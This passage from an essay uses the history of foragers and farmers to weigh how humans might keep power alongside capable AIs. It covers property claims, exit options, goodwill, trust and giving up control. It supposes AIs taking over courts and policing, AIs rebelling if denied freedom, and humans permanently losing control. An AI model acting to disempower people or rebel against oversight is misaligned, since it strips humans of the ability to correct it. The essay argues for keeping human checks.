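Humans will probably have something AIs need for a while, because humans own the data centres and power stations and are still better at much physical work. Selling property to AIs can keep the peace only until it is all sold, as Salib and Goldstein note. After that, humans would need useful work to offer. Foragers' fish and honey kept their value to farmers for centuries, but AI developers are trying to automate every kind of work they can.

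AIs have no use for food, and they could run in deserts or in space, where few people want to live. That gives them more room to avoid humans than farmers had to avoid foragers. But they need energy, metals and sites for buildings, and they may later want what they don't want today, as farmers came to want Bushmanland.

Enforceable claims are the most promising of the four because they already exist. Governments, courts and police forces run by people protect human property, and AIs that own property might support these institutions. But claims depend on officials' willingness to enforce them. The San in Botswana won in court and still waited more than four years for the right to use their own borehole. If AIs come to do most of the work of judges, police and soldiers, human claims will depend on whether those AIs are willing to enforce them.

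Freedom to leave looks the most doubtful. An Agta family can move camp when a farmer treats it badly, but humans have nowhere to go that AIs can't reach more easily. Humans could maintain farms, power grids and hospitals that they can run without AI, which would give them some of the bargaining power that the forest gave the Mbuti. But this would be expensive, and any country or company that did it would be at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't.

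### Goodwill, trust and giving up power

A peaceful attitude towards AI can mean at least three things. A person can wish AIs well and want people to treat them decently. She can trust AIs to treat humans decently in return. Or she can accept that humans will lose most of their power. Barnett holds versions of all three, but someone could easily hold the first and reject the others.

The forager record gives little reason to avoid goodwill toward AIs. Friendly foragers sometimes fared badly, like the Hitnü, who chose contact and lost a third of their people to measles. But hostile ones didn't clearly do better, and the San who fought the trekboers lost almost everything. Kindness from the stronger party often mattered a great deal, as when missionaries saved many Aché lives by nursing people through their first epidemics. Humans are currently stronger than AIs, so if AIs can suffer, people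 today are closer to the position of the missionaries and trekboers than to that of the foragers.

AI developers disagree even about whether to protect models' welfare. In late 2026, Anthropic favoured doing so for its models, while Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, opposed it. But treating models decently doesn't require giving them any power, so even people who worry mainly about control can oppose abusing them.

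The forager record gives little support for trusting AIs on goodwill alone. Farmers who depended on foragers for meat and fish often kept their agreements with them for generations. Promises that depended only on goodwill were much less reliable, as California's tribes found with their treaties and the Yora found when their missionaries went on leave. Developers can train and test AIs, which foragers could never do with farmers. If those methods work well, they could justify more trust than this history suggests. Until then, it seems wiser to rely on AIs only where they gain from cooperating or where people can check and correct what they do.

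The record counts most heavily against accepting a loss of power. Foragers who could no longer defend their land or move away had to live with whatever their neighbours decided, and few ever regained their independence. Humans may likewise be unable to take back control if they give it up too early, whereas they could still hand it over later if AIs prove trustworthy. Barnett could reply that waiting is unjust to AIs that already deserve freedom, and that AIs with no prospect of freedom have more reason to rebel. Both points have some force, but they support giving AIs some rights, which doesn't require giving up control. Salib and Goldstein, for example, would let AIs trade, own property and sue, but they think that giving AIs rights to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private, would make humans less safe.
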